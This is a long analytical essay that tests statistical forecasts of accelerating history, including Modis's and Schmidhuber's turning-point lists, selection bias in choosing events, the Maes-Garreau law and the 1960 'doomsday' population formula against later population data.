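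R² is also a poor guide to the date. Refitting Modis's list with β held at 1 gives an R² of 0.999 when T is set to 2005, 2029 or 2050, and 0.998 when T is set to 2100.

The squared errors are more informative. They are 78 per cent larger for 2100 than for 2029, so the list contains some evidence for the earlier date. But about four-fifths of that difference comes from two intervals, 1900 to 1950 and 1950 to 1995. Without them, the errors for 2100 are only 9 per cent larger than for 2029. Korotayev's curve covers ten billion years, yet its end date depends mainly on three events in the twentieth century, a weakness it shares with Schmidhuber's lifetime list.

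Part of the regularity also comes from the way Modis built his list. He collected 302 events from thirteen sources and sorted them into time bins that grow geometrically with age, choosing the bins so that each held one cluster of events. He then took one date from each cluster. The ages of dates picked this way tend to grow by a fairly steady factor, even if the ages of the original events don't. Panov didn't bin his events, so binning can't be the whole explanation.

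Korotayev expects a slowdown chiefly because world population left its own hyperbolic path in the early 1970s. The fit itself can't predict one, since a hyperbola keeps rising until it reaches T. He also limits the acceleration to the evolution of complexity on Earth. In *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History* (2024), he finds that cosmic development slowed down for its first few billion years. A curve that starts with the Milky Way therefore joins two different processes.

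### Modis's bell curve

Modis wanted to measure complexity, and he began with a definition:

importance = complexity added × time to the next event

He treated an event as more important if it changed more or if the world it created lasted longer. He then assumed that all 28 turning points were equally important, reasoning that only the greatest events had made the list. If importance is always 1, the complexity an event adds is 1 divided by the number of years until the next event. Modern physics in 1900 adds 1/50, or 0.020, and the cluster of 1950 adds 1/45, or 0.022. He could not calculate a value for the Internet in 2002 because nobody knew when the next turning point would come.

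Because recent events are too close together to distinguish on an ordinary time axis, Modis plotted complexity against each event's number in the list and fitted two curves. One is an exponential, on which complexity multiplies by 2.13 at every event. The other is the slope of a logistic curve, a bell shape that rises almost exponentially at first, levels off to a peak and then falls symmetrically. It peaks at event 27.89, or about 1990.

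The fits lead to opposite forecasts. The dates below are from Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*.

| Turning point after the Internet | Bell-shaped curve | Exponential over event number |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2033 | 2009 |
| 2nd | 2078 | 2015 |
| 3rd | 2146 | 2018 |
| 4th | 2270 | 2020 |
| 5th | 2515 | 2021 |

An exponential curve fitted to the turning points implies that they arrive every six days by 2022 and that infinite change follows within a year, whereas a bell curve implies that nobody born today will see more than two turning points.

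Modis preferred the bell curve partly because it fitted better. He compared the curves by chi-squared, which measures each miss relative to the estimated error of the data point. If a curve fits as well as the errors allow, its chi-squared should be about equal to the number of degrees of freedom. The exponential had a chi-squared of 28.3 on 25 degrees of freedom and the bell curve 20.2 on 24, so both fits are acceptable. A drop of 8 for one extra parameter would normally be good evidence for the bell curve, but only if the error estimates are sound. Modis "arbitrarily" assigned the average error to clusters with a single event, which include those of the last hundred years.

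With Modis's fitted parameters, the exponential and the bell curve both predict about 61 years for the interval after 1900, which was actually 50. For the interval after 1950, the exponential predicts 29 years and the bell curve 42, while Modis's list has 45. If he had followed the 1950 cluster with the personal computer of 1981 instead of the Internet, the interval would have been 31 years and the last point would have favoured the exponential. By 2012 Modis himself called the bell curve's slightly better fit and the position of the last point "weak arguments", and he relied more on how implausible the exponential's forecasts were.

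Using a different list of turning points moves the peak by more than a century. A reviewer pointed Modis to thirteen "critical transitions" compiled by Richard Coren, and the bell curve fitted them excellently, with a midpoint around 1860. Modis called this "exceptionally good agreement" with 1990, though he added that it had to be partly luck. The gap of about 130 years is small on a scale of billions of years, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether change is speeding up now, because it covers the whole age of electricity, flight and computing.

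In an update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the exponential predicted turning points in 2008, 2015 and 2018 and that none appeared. This out-of-sample test counts against the exponential, but Modis both made the forecasts and judged whether they had come true. Someone else might count the smartphone of 2007 or the deep-learning breakthrough of 2012 as a turning point, and his method has no rule for excluding them.

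### The 2025 revision

Modis (2025), in *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, rebuilt the list for human history alone. He combined events from Carl Sagan, the Nobel laureate Paul Boyer, a colleague and himself with 25 that ChatGPT supplied and he edited. He also wrote to more than a hundred Nobel laureates, and two of them and two other scientists each suggested one or two additions. He grouped the resulting 128 events into 14 turning points, from the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago to artificial intelligence in 2023. He gives AI about the same importance as the Internet.

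The bell curve is

complexity = Mα / [(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))(1 + e^(α(x − x₀)))]

where x is the event's number, x₀ is the position of the peak, α sets the steepness and M is the ceiling of the underlying logistic curve. Fitting all 128 events gave M = 0.1945, α = 0.7907 and x₀ = 13.75, with an R² of 0.985. A second fit used only the 56 events that appeared at least twice, and gave an R² of 0.980.

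The Internet, event 13, can serve as a worked example. The exponent α(x − x₀) is 0.7907 × (−0.75), or −0.593. The two brackets are 1 + 1.809 and 1 + 0.553, and their product is 4.36. Dividing Mα, which is 0.1538, by 4.36 gives 0.0353 turning points per year, or one every 28.4 years. The actual interval from the Internet to AI was 28 years.

For AI, event 14, the same calculation gives 0.0381, or 26 years, which puts the next turning point in 2049. Modis's table gives 0.0350 and 2052. For the following turning point, his parameters give 2082, but his table gives 2092. The table would fit a peak near event 13.25 rather than 13.75, so the paper contains an error somewhere. The forecast is also sensitive to the position of the peak, since moving it by half an event changes the second date by ten years. His published forecasts, which combine the two fits, are 2050 to 2052 for the next turning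 point and 2085 to 2092 for the one after.

All thirteen fitted points lie before the peak, so the paper's main conclusion, that complexity will fall, is an extrapolation from the rising part of the curve. Only the last four points help much to locate the peak, because up to the Renaissance (event 9) the bell curve stays within 5 per cent of a pure exponential, which has no peak.

The R² of 0.985 adds little reassurance. Modis calculated it on complexity itself rather than on its logarithm, and the early values are so close to zero that they barely affect it. The last three intervals, of 55, 44 and 28 years, supply about three-quarters of the variation, and a curve with three adjustable parameters should be able to get close to three points.

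A rival curve, a straight line through the logarithms of the same thirteen intervals, also has an R² of 0.98. On that line each interval is 44 per cent of the one before, the next turning point comes in 2029, and the series converges in 2033. The recent intervals in Modis's list support him, because they have been shrinking more slowly than the older ones did. The line gives 13 years for the interval between the Internet and AI, less than half the actual figure, and the interval before it was also longer than the line predicts, but the pattern rests on only these two intervals.

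The next table repeats the straight-line fit, ending the list of events earlier each time. The results show how little the data constrain the date.

| Last turning point in the list | Each interval as a share of the one before | Convergence date |
|---|---|---|
| Modern physics (1896) | 40 per cent | 1965 |
| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor (1951) | 41 per cent | 1982 |
| Internet, human genome (1995) | 42 per cent | 2012 |
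| Artificial intelligence (2023) | 44 per cent | 2033 |

If history were converging on a fixed date, the estimate should settle as events accumulate. Instead, it has moved later by 17, 30 and 21 years, and it always falls within a lifetime of the last entry. The bell curve's peak has also moved later. It was at about 1990 in the 2002 paper, and adding AI moves it to about 2016, three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI.

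### What equal importance does

With importance fixed at 1, an event's complexity is the reciprocal of the number of years until the next event. Modis hasn't measured anything about the Internet or the steam engine apart from their dates. Revising the date of the next event therefore changes an event's complexity, an odd consequence that he accepts. His earlier work put the turning point after the Internet (1995) in 2033, which gave the Internet a complexity of 1/38, or 0.026. When he placed AI at 2023, the Internet's complexity rose by about a third, to 1/28, or 0.036.

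The assumption also affects the shape of the curve. If the Internet and the human genome together mattered twice as much as the average turning point, their complexity would be 2/28, or 0.071. That is close to the 0.075 on the straight-line fit, so the bend at the end of the data would largely disappear. If they mattered half as much, the value would be 0.018, below that of the previous event, and complexity would already be falling. Modis's forecast of decline therefore depends on knowing the relative importance of turning points to within a factor of two or better, and few historians would claim to know that for the Internet and the printing press.

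### Modis against Kurzweil

In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis makes a broader argument that doesn't depend on turning points. He argues that natural growth, from rabbits in a fenced field to sales of a new product, is logistic and never exponential for long. He calculates that when a logistic curve reaches 13 per cent of its ceiling, it is already visibly below the matching exponential curve, with a gap of about 15 per cent. From there it can grow only about sevenfold. He applies this to the "knee" of Kurzweil's curves, the point where growth begins to have dramatic effects. In his examples the knee comes at 7 to 13 per cent of the ceiling, which leaves at most a fourteenfold rise, and he thinks that is too little for a singularity.

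Modis also objects to Kurzweil's use of r², the squared correlation, as proof of a good fit. A nearly vertical straight line and a nearly horizontal one are perfectly correlated, yet neither describes the other well. The objection is sound, and it also applies to Korotayev's 0.999 and partly to Modis's own figures from 2025. Modis did check that his fitted values matched the data in size as well as in pattern, but he had only thirteen points, all from a rising trend, so the check can't confirm a later fall.

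The best reply to the argument about S-curves, which Modis attributes to Kurzweil, is that each technology levels off but another then takes over, so the chain of S-curves keeps the overall trend going. For example, vacuum tubes gave way to transistors, and transistors to chips. Modis answers that the chain itself follows an S-curve, so it must also level off eventually.

That may well be true, but it doesn't establish when growth will level off or at what height. A logistic curve at 1 per cent of its ceiling is only 1 per cent below the matching exponential, so someone who sees no bend can't tell whether tenfold or thousandfold growth lies ahead. Modis reaches his fourteenfold limit by assuming that the knee has arrived, but where the knee falls is a matter of judgement. His own work on errors put the uncertainty in the ceiling at up to 75 per cent for a population curve that had covered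 23 per cent of its course. The complexity data of 2025 cover about 36 per cent of their curve.

One of the chapter's forecasts shows how the method can fail. Modis wrote that Internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling, at 72 per cent of the population, and that use in the European Union would not rise much above 67 per cent. About nine in ten people in both places now use it. He had allowed for a second wave of growth after a lull, but mainly in countries that still lacked the infrastructure. In the United States and Europe, he mistook a pause between two S-curves for a ceiling, and Kurzweil says growth continues through just such a succession of curves.

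## Checking whether the choice of events creates the acceleration

Every curve so far is based on a list of turning points that was taken as given. But such a list also depends on what its author remembered, and people know far more about the last century than about the tenth. Retrospective selection is the tendency to include more events from the recent past than from the distant past when listing what mattered. If this tendency is strong enough, a history that moved at a steady pace will seem to accelerate towards the author's present.

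Schmidhuber raises this objection himself at the end of his 2006 paper. He suggests that personal memory and history books may follow the same rule, giving equal space to intervals that double in length going back in time. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would get about as much space as the period from four to eight. Only the most important events of a long interval would be remembered or recorded, so the events we know of would cluster near the present whatever had actually happened. He thinks this may explain why people in every age have predicted that the end was near.

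### A historian in 1525

Schmidhuber illustrates the point with an imaginary historian in 1525. Western printing began around 1444, Europeans reached America 48 years later, and the Reformation followed after another 24. If the gaps kept halving, the historian would expect the next major events in 1528, 1534 and 1537, with the series converging in 1540.

The example is contrived, as any example with three events would be. With the more usual dates of 1450 for Gutenberg's press and 1517 for the Reformation, the gaps are 42 and 25 years and the series converges in 1554. Even so, an intelligent person in 1525 could have believed the argument.

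The three events were still remembered in 2006, but by then they had merged. In 1525 they were 81, 33 and 9 years old, so the oldest was nine times the age of the youngest, a range of more than three doublings. By 2006 they were 562, 514 and 490 years old, a range of only a fifth of a doubling, and Schmidhuber put all three into a single entry of his list. The telephone, the transistor and the Web may merge in the same way for a historian in 2500.

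### A null model with no acceleration

A null model shows how much of the pattern this kind of memory can produce. Suppose that one important event happened every year for the past 40,960 years, so that history had no acceleration at all. Suppose also that a historian's chance of remembering an event is 1.44 divided by its age in years. The chance is 14 per cent for an event 10 years old, 1.4 per cent at 100 years, and about 1 in 28,000 at 40,960 years. The expected number of remembered events between age a and age 2a is

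∫ (1.44/x) dx from a to 2a = 1.44 × ln 2 = 1

The answer doesn't depend on a. There are 12 doublings from 10 to 40,960 years, so the historian remembers about 12 events out of nearly 41,000. On average, one of them comes from the 10 years between 10 and 20 years ago, and one comes from the oldest 20,480 years.

Gaps between remembered events therefore grow in proportion to the events' age, so a log-log plot of gap against age shows a rising straight line with some scatter. The next table compares this pattern with a list whose gaps halve exactly, like Schmidhuber's.

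| | Random memory, chance falling as 1/age | Gaps that halve exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Events per doubling of age | 1 on average | 1 |
| Empty doublings out of 12 | about 4 | none |
| Gap as a share of the older event's age | 18 to 62 per cent for the middle half of gaps | 50 per cent |
| R² of the log-log line | roughly 0.8 | 1 |
| Date on which the list converges | the year of writing | the end date of the scale |

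The R² of 0.8 would be higher for a longer list. With the same scatter, a list spanning 28 doublings, about the range of Modis's list from the Milky Way to the twentieth century, gives an R² of about 0.96. Random memory would ordinarily produce intervals like the three quoted earlier from that list, which were 38, 50 and 59 per cent of the age.

Schmidhuber's list is much too regular for this model. If 12 events fell at random among 12 doublings, the chance of exactly one in each would be about 1 in 18,600. But he started from the scale and looked for an event to match each point, so the regularity comes from his method. Anyone who picks one event per doubling would produce an equally regular list, even from a history with no acceleration.

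He mentions a second kind of memory decay, in which all events older than n years share an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. He calls it similar to the first, but memory falls off much faster with age, because each doubling gets half as much as the next more recent one. A historian who kept one event from the oldest of the 12 doublings would have to keep 2,048 from the newest. None of the published lists has that pattern, so equal memory per doubling is the version worth testing.

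The null model also reproduces the hyperbola from the previous section. If every gap is half the older event's age, the rate of turning points is 2/(now − t), where "now" is the year of writing. Korotayev's two curves have the same form, also with a numerator of about 2. The numerator depends mostly on how many events an author chooses to list. With two events per doubling of age instead of one, it would be 3.4.

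A real process can also produce this shape. Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2024), in *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, derive both curves from a theory in which new things arise by combining existing ones. Each addition raises the number of possible combinations by a constant factor, so each turning point brings the next one closer. They estimate that each turning point multiplies the rate by 1.67 on Modis's list and 1.84 on Panov's. The infinity comes from treating time as continuous, they caution, and the step-by-step version of their model never reaches it at a finite date. They also warn against using these parameters for long-range forecasts.

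Real acceleration and selective memory can produce the same curve, so a better fit won't show which one is responsible. But real acceleration should give every observer the same convergence date, while selective memory should give each observer a date close to his own time. Korotayev's fit to the list Modis published in 2002 gives a date of 2029, 27 years later, which seems to favour real acceleration. However, the curve had the same R² of 0.999 with the date set to 2005, only three years after publication.

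### What Franklin would have drawn

Kurzweil's chart of turning points set off an argument about whether the choice of events creates the acceleration. Kevin Drum (2005), in *The Singularity*, a post for the Washington Monthly, noticed that the line on the chart stopped about thirty years before Kurzweil's book came out. He extended it to the month before his post and found that major inventions should now be arriving about a week apart. This is because the gap between each event and the next is about half the event's age on the line, so an event two weeks old has a successor after one week.

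The writer Kevin Kelly, a former editor of Wired, generalised the point in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, Kelly argued, it would have put the singularity in 1800. (Franklin died in 1790, but any observer will do.)

Kurzweil answered that a log-log line can't be extended in this way, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't cross into the future. He said the chart shows only that the pace of change has accelerated. He is right about the axis, but the null model produces the same line without any acceleration. The chart therefore can't support even his weaker claim without evidence that its events are a fair sample.

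Kelly's argument has a gap too. Suppose history really is converging on 2040, with turning points where Schmidhuber's scale puts them. An observer in 1800 who used those same events would have seen this:

| Turning point | Years to the next | Age in 1800 | Gap as a share of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8200 BCE | 5,120 | 10,000 | 51 per cent |
| 3080 BCE | 2,560 | 4,880 | 52 per cent |
| 520 BCE | 1,280 | 2,320 | 55 per cent |
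| 760 | 640 | 1,040 | 62 per cent |
| 1400 | 320 | 400 | 80 per cent |

Every share is 50 per cent when measured from 2040, but when measured from 1800 the shares rise and the recent end of the line bends upwards. Franklin would have drawn a straight line to 1800 only if he had listed many eighteenth-century turning points that later historians dropped. He may well have done so, but Kelly only assumes it.

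The bend can also be used to test modern lists. In Modis's list, the gap after 1900 is 49 per cent of the time from 1900 to 2002, and the gap after 1950 is 87 per cent of the time from 1950 to 2002. If the events converge on 2029, these figures should be 63 and 76 per cent. If the pattern comes from memory, with equal space given to each doubling of age, both should be 50 per cent. The first gap fits memory better and the second fits convergence better, so the result is inconclusive.

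### Moving the observer

Deleting the recent entries from a list and fitting it again is an easy test for retrospective selection, but a weaker one than it seems. Suppose a historian in 2025 lists events that are 1,280, 640, 320, 160, 80, 40, 20 and 10 years old. Cutting the list off at 1945 leaves gaps of 640, 320, 160 and 80 years, which still converge on 2025. The pattern survives because the historian chose the older events from the vantage point of 2025 too.

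Refitting can still show that a list has no stable convergence date. Shortening Modis's 2025 list in the previous section moved the date by decades. That counts against a fixed end point, but it isn't evidence for a memory effect, because a perfect memory effect would have given 2025 every time.

The test requires lists that people wrote in earlier centuries. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison for human history, but two famous books allow a rough trial. Jacques-Bénigne Bossuet, a French bishop, divided the past into twelve epochs in his *Discourse on Universal History* of 1681. From Solomon's temple to Charlemagne, the gaps between the starts of these epochs are roughly 250, 220, 330, 200, 310 and 490 years. The gaps don't shrink towards Bossuet's time, but he stopped at the year 800 because he planned to treat later centuries separately. He was also writing sacred history,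 in which the great events were long past.

The Marquis de Condorcet believed in progress, and his *Sketch* of the human mind, written in 1793 and 1794, looks more modern. Its last epochs run from about the Crusades (1096) to printing (about 1450), Descartes (1637) and the French Republic (1792). The first gap is 354 years and the second is 187, nearly half as long. If the gaps kept shrinking at that rate, they would converge on 1846. But the last gap is 155 years, so the shrinkage almost stops as the list reaches Condorcet's lifetime.

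These two cases already weaken the claim that every observer sees events crowd towards the present. What the writer thinks history is about seems to matter as much as how memory works. The convergence dates from different periods do vary widely, though:

| List | Written | Convergence date | Years after writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condorcet, first two gaps | 1794 | 1846 | 52 |
| Adams | 1909 | 1921 | 12 |
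| Meyer | 1947 | about 2190 | 243 |
| Modis, fitted by Korotayev | 2002 | 2029 | 27 |
| Schmidhuber, computing series | 2003 | 2040 | 37 |
| Modis, straight-line fit | 2025 | 2033 | 8 |

If there were a single real convergence date, every row should give roughly the same one. The dates from this century's three lists agree to within 11 years, while those from the three older lists are spread over more than three centuries. This gives some support to the objection, but six lists is a small sample, and Meyer's doesn't fit the objection because it stops at 1750, leaving out almost two hundred years of his own recent past. Schmidhuber has given 2040 in every version since 2003, but he carried the date forward without refitting it, so its stability isn't evidence that the date is real.

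A better study would fix its selection rule before anyone looked at the dates. It might take every chapter division in the ten best-selling world histories of each century, or every event that gets more than a page in an encyclopedia. Modis states his rule explicitly, which is to keep events that appear at least twice in his data, but it favors events that are famous now.

The study would also need sources that aren't copied from one another. Modis and Panov chose their events independently, but both learned their history in the twentieth century, so Chinese and Islamic chronicles would be a harder test than another two modern Western lists.

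### The forecaster's own wishes

Wishful thinking is another possible source of bias, besides memory. Schmidhuber writes that he would very much like to witness the convergence and that, having been born in 1963, he perhaps shouldn't expect to live long past 2040. The 80-year lifetime he uses as a unit would take him to 2043. He warns, here and in the companion paper, that this may lead him to find patterns that suit his wishes and overlook others. His wish could have influenced the date, because the choice of 2040 over 2100 rests on a handful of recent events.

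The Maes–Garreau law is the suspicion that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the predictor's lifetime, at the latest just before its end. Kevin Kelly formulated it in The Technium's *The Maes-Garreau Point*, based on hunches by Pattie Maes and Joel Garreau. In 1993 Maes, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, gave a talk about colleagues who expected to upload their minds into computers. She had plotted their predicted dates against the years they would turn seventy, and according to her colleague Rodney Brooks, the two matched for every one of them. Garreau, a journalist, noticed a similar hope about other technologies.

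The original evidence is thin. Maes did not keep her data. Kelly collected predictions of the singularity and found that about half of the predicted dates fell within the predictor's lifetime, on the generous assumption that everyone lives to 100.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, ran a larger test. From a database of 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, they kept the 55 for which they could estimate the predictor's lifespan, and compared each predicted date with the predictor's expected death. Only 12 of the 55 (22 per cent) fell within five years of it. If the dates were spread evenly over the thirty years before and after death, about 17 per cent would fall in that window by chance.

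AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a second check on a later version of the same data. If everyone expected AI when they were 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of 20, so age and waiting time would have a correlation of −1. The actual correlation was close to zero, at −0.017.

Both checks test a stricter law than Kelly's. Kelly claimed only that predictions fall within the forecaster's lifetime, so a young forecaster who expects AI in ten years fits his law but misses Armstrong and Sotala's window by decades. AI Impacts adds that the motive should be strongest for events that might save the forecaster from death, such as uploading or a singularity, and weaker for human-level AI. Schmidhuber's convergence belongs with the singularities. The tests therefore show that AI forecasters as a group do not time AI for their own last years, but they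 provide little evidence about the few people who predict an end to history as we know it.

Armstrong and Sotala found better support for another habit, a preference for dates 16 to 25 years away. About a third of the predictions fell in that range. They also concluded that experts and non-experts make similar predictions, but Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced that finding to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The lifespan test doesn't depend on that distinction.

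A forecast that always puts the event about twenty years away would behave much like the null model, because its predicted date would get later as time passed. Schmidhuber's date, by contrast, was 34 years away in 2006, outside the favoured range, and has come closer each year since.

### Replies to the objection

Modis takes the memory objection seriously. He recalls being told that Facebook belonged on his list because it mattered as much as the Internet, and he asks whether anyone will know what either was in a thousand years. He answers that a handful of events of the very highest importance, chosen from 700,000 years, should survive the passage of time. His forecasts depend mainly on the six turning points since the Renaissance, and he thinks it unlikely that people have forgotten anything that important in so short a time. He also does not expect to find recent turning points that nobody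 has recognised, since people saw the importance of the Internet and AI at once.

He is probably right about forgetting, but the events of 1525 suggest that merging matters more. Printing, the European discovery of America and the Reformation are all still famous, yet they count as one turning point. Modis's way of binning events makes such merging likely. Quick recognition of recent events may also contribute, since he listed AI alongside the printing press within two years of the date he gives for AI. He calculates statistical errors from the spread of each cluster but does not try to estimate systematic errors, such as retrospective selection.

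Combining many lists has a similar weakness. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, argues that the straight line does not depend on his own choice of events, because it also appears when he combines fifteen lists from sources such as the Encyclopaedia Britannica, the American Museum of Natural History and Carl Sagan. Averaging fifteen independent estimates cuts random error by a factor of nearly four, but it does not reduce a bias they all share. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary. Two of the lists are by the same author, Modis, so the fifteen are not fully independent.

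Another reply is that the crowding of events towards the present may be real. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra DeBoer On Temporal Copernicanism* distinguishes events spread evenly over calendar time, such as asteroid strikes, from events spread evenly over people. If inventions are spread evenly over people, a century with more people will have more inventions, even if no individual has become more inventive.

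Population growth roughly matches the shrinking gaps in recent history. On Schmidhuber's scale, the gap after 2000 is an eighth of the gap after 1720, and world population grew roughly ninefold between those dates. The match fails over the longer run from 8200 BCE to 1720, when the gaps shrink by a factor of 32 but population probably grew more than a hundredfold. Population growth could therefore explain some crowding even if memory had no effect, but it doesn't explain the halving rule.

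Showing that a list of events is biased removes one reason to expect machine intelligence by 2040, but it isn't evidence that machine intelligence will come later. In a reply to a reader in early 2026, Kelly agreed that a sudden phase change could come any day, and regretted having conflated that idea with the intelligence explosion.

The most promising reply is to replace lists of events with measured quantities such as population and output, so that nobody has to judge what was important enough to include. Ancient figures are partly guesswork, and whoever reconstructs them can bring in assumptions about growth, but other researchers can check for these errors without agreeing on what mattered in history.

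## Testing the claim on world population

*Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a famous forecast of world population, fitted a hyperbolic curve to almost two thousand years of estimates and found that the curve became infinite in late 2026. The paper's full title gives the day as Friday, 13 November. On that day, the world had a little over 8 billion people, and many countries were worrying about too few births rather than too many.

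### The 1960 formula

Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist at the University of Illinois and a leader in cybernetics, the study of how systems regulate themselves. Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot were two of his students. Their paper starts from the usual biological model, in which animals compete for food and space, so crowding lowers each individual's productivity, meaning births minus deaths per head. This gives logistic growth, which slows as numbers rise and fits fruit flies in milk bottles and bacteria in dishes.

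The paper argues that people may be different because they can communicate. They form coalitions, and if these eventually take in everyone, the whole population is in effect one player in a game against nature. A larger coalition might protect its members better. Von Foerster and his students therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, N:

growth rate = a₀·N^(1/k)

This is the general growth equation with a scale effect, B, of 1/k. Its solution is

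N = K/(t₀ − t)^k

where t₀ is the convergence date, which the paper calls doomsday.

To find the constants, they collected 24 population estimates from encyclopedias, almanacs and official yearbooks, after dropping any that seemed to copy another. A least-squares fit gave these values:

| Constant | Value | Stated error |
|---|---|---|
| t₀ | 2026.87 | ± 5.50 years |
| K | 1.79 × 10¹¹ | ± 0.14 × 10¹¹ |
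| k | 0.990 | ± 0.009 |

The typical error was about 7 per cent. When k is 0.99, B is 1.01, so the growth rate is almost exactly proportional to population.

The forecast's two decimal places narrow the date only to 12–16 November, and von Foerster picked the 13th as a joke because it was his birthday. In Newsweek's *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains the joke and points out that the forecast had a margin of error of five and a half years either way. The forecast therefore covered 2021 to 2032.

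Two of the paper's secondary constants are wrong, though neither error affects the date. The paper's formulas imply that a₀ equals k/K^(1/k), or about 4.3 × 10⁻¹². The paper gives 5.5 × 10⁻¹², which is k/K and would be right only if k were 1. It also gives the time to the next doubling as 0.445 of the time left, but its formula, 1 − 2^(−1/k), gives 0.503.

The claim that the date had been stable for centuries is more doubtful. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted it to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. This would be good evidence of a real convergence date, but the paper doesn't show the calculations. In *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*, the physicist Yakovenko (2025) uses modern population estimates and gets a very different result. His curve for 10,000 BCE to 1700 becomes infinite in 3130, eleven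 centuries later than his curve for the years after 1700.

The paper also presents its forecast as a small extrapolation, extending the data by only 4 per cent. That figure is about right as a share of 1,958 years, but over those added years the curve climbs from under 3 billion people to infinity.

### The forecast against the record

The next table compares the formula with later population figures. For 1990, for example, the time left is 36.87 years. Raising that to the power 0.99 gives 35.56, and dividing 179 billion by 35.56 gives a predicted population of 5.03 billion. The population figures up to 1990 come from *Population Growth and Technological Change* by the economist Kremer (1993). He took those before 1920 from a historical atlas published in 1978. The last two figures are United Nations estimates.

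| Year | Formula (billions) | Later figure (billions) | Formula's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.170 | −44 per cent |
| 1000 | 0.187 | 0.265 | −30 per cent |
| 1500 | 0.362 | 0.425 | −15 per cent |
| 1800 | 0.833 | 0.900 | −7 per cent |
| 1960 | 2.79 | 3.02 | −8 per cent |
| 1990 | 5.03 | 5.33 | −6 per cent |
| 2000 | 6.88 | 6.17 | +12 per cent |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.89 | +237 per cent |

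The early rows show that the 7 per cent fit depended on the estimates available in 1960. Historians later raised the figure for the year 1 well above the curve.

The formula did much better after publication. Thirty years later, it was 6 per cent too low, which is within its typical error, and few long-range forecasts do as well. It then failed quickly. A straight line between the actual figures for 1990 and 2000 crosses the formula's curve in about 1994, after which the formula was too high. Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), by the historian Alan MacEachern, dates the failure to around 1993, and *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (2026), by the data journalist Shendruk, also puts it in the 1990s.

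Moving the date later by the stated error of 5.5 years, with the other constants unchanged, still gives a forecast of 14.8 billion people for 2020, nearly twice the actual number.

Growth rates reveal the problem much earlier than totals do. The next table gives average growth per year.

| Decade | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1.38 per cent | 1.82 per cent |
| 1960s | 1.60 per cent | 2.02 per cent |
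| 1970s | 1.91 per cent | 1.86 per cent |
| 1980s | 2.38 per cent | 1.81 per cent |
| 1990s | 3.13 per cent | 1.46 per cent |

In the 1970s, world population began growing more slowly than the formula predicted, and its growth never caught up. But population had grown faster than predicted in the 1950s and 1960s, so the total stayed ahead of the formula for about another twenty years. During that time, supporters kept comparing totals. "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", a 1987 article in Science by the systems scientist Umpleby, is listed in his bibliography in *Papers on World Population*. Its title was accurate because the total was still ahead, although growth had been too slow for the formula for more than a decade.

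### Kremer's loop between people and ideas

The coalition argument of 1960 explains why growth might speed up, but not why the growth rate should be proportional to population. Kremer derived that relationship from two assumptions about the economy.

He first assumes that each person's chance of inventing something doesn't depend on how many other people there are. An invention takes the same effort to make whether a thousand people use it or a billion. Ten times as many people therefore produce ten times as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. If p is population and g is research productivity per person, technology grows at the rate g·p.

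The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that the food supply limits population. Whenever better technology raises income per head, population grows until income falls back to its old level. With a fixed amount of land,

income per head = A·p^(α−1)

where A is the level of technology and α, which is below 1, measures how much extra people add to output. If α is two-thirds, constant income requires population to rise with the cube of technology, so a 1 per cent improvement supports about 3 per cent more people.

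Putting the two assumptions together gives

growth rate of population = g·p/(1 − α)

This is the 1960 law with k equal to 1. People produce ideas, those ideas make it possible to support more people, and the cycle speeds up as it repeats.

The economist Charles Jones objected that the first assumption is too generous, because new ideas may get harder to find. Kremer worked out a version in which each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage. Population growth is then proportional to p^(2/3), so B falls from 1 to 2/3, but the curve still reaches infinity at a finite date.

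Economists have tested the Malthusian half separately. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before 1500 and found that better land and technology led to denser populations but not to noticeably richer ones, as Malthus's theory implies.

### A million years of data

Kremer tested the whole feedback loop on population estimates from one million BC to 1990, divided into 37 periods of very unequal length. He compared the population at the start of each period with its average growth rate during the period. Each additional billion people was associated with annual growth about 0.52 percentage points higher, and the fitted line passed almost exactly through zero, as his model predicts. Population accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Starting from 5.33 billion people in 1990, this relationship would produce an infinite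 population in 2026, but Kremer did not expect the relationship to last.

A historian who believed in acceleration could have built it into the ancient population estimates. Kremer replies that his main source seems to reflect a different view, that long plateaus were broken by bursts of growth after major inventions. He adds that random errors would weaken the pattern. If an estimate is too low, the growth that follows looks too high, so small populations appear to grow fast. Two other sets of estimates gave almost the same slope, and a third, with only five periods, gave a steeper one.

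The results are less convincing for the years before 1600. If the growth rate is proportional to population, a tenfold rise in average population should bring a tenfold rise in the average growth rate. Kremer's figures imply an average of roughly 20 million people between 10,000 BC and the year 1, and 270 million from then to 1600. Average population therefore rose about 13-fold, but annual growth only doubled, from 0.037 to 0.073 per cent. Larger populations did grow faster over the long run, as Kremer says, but by much less than his simple model requires.

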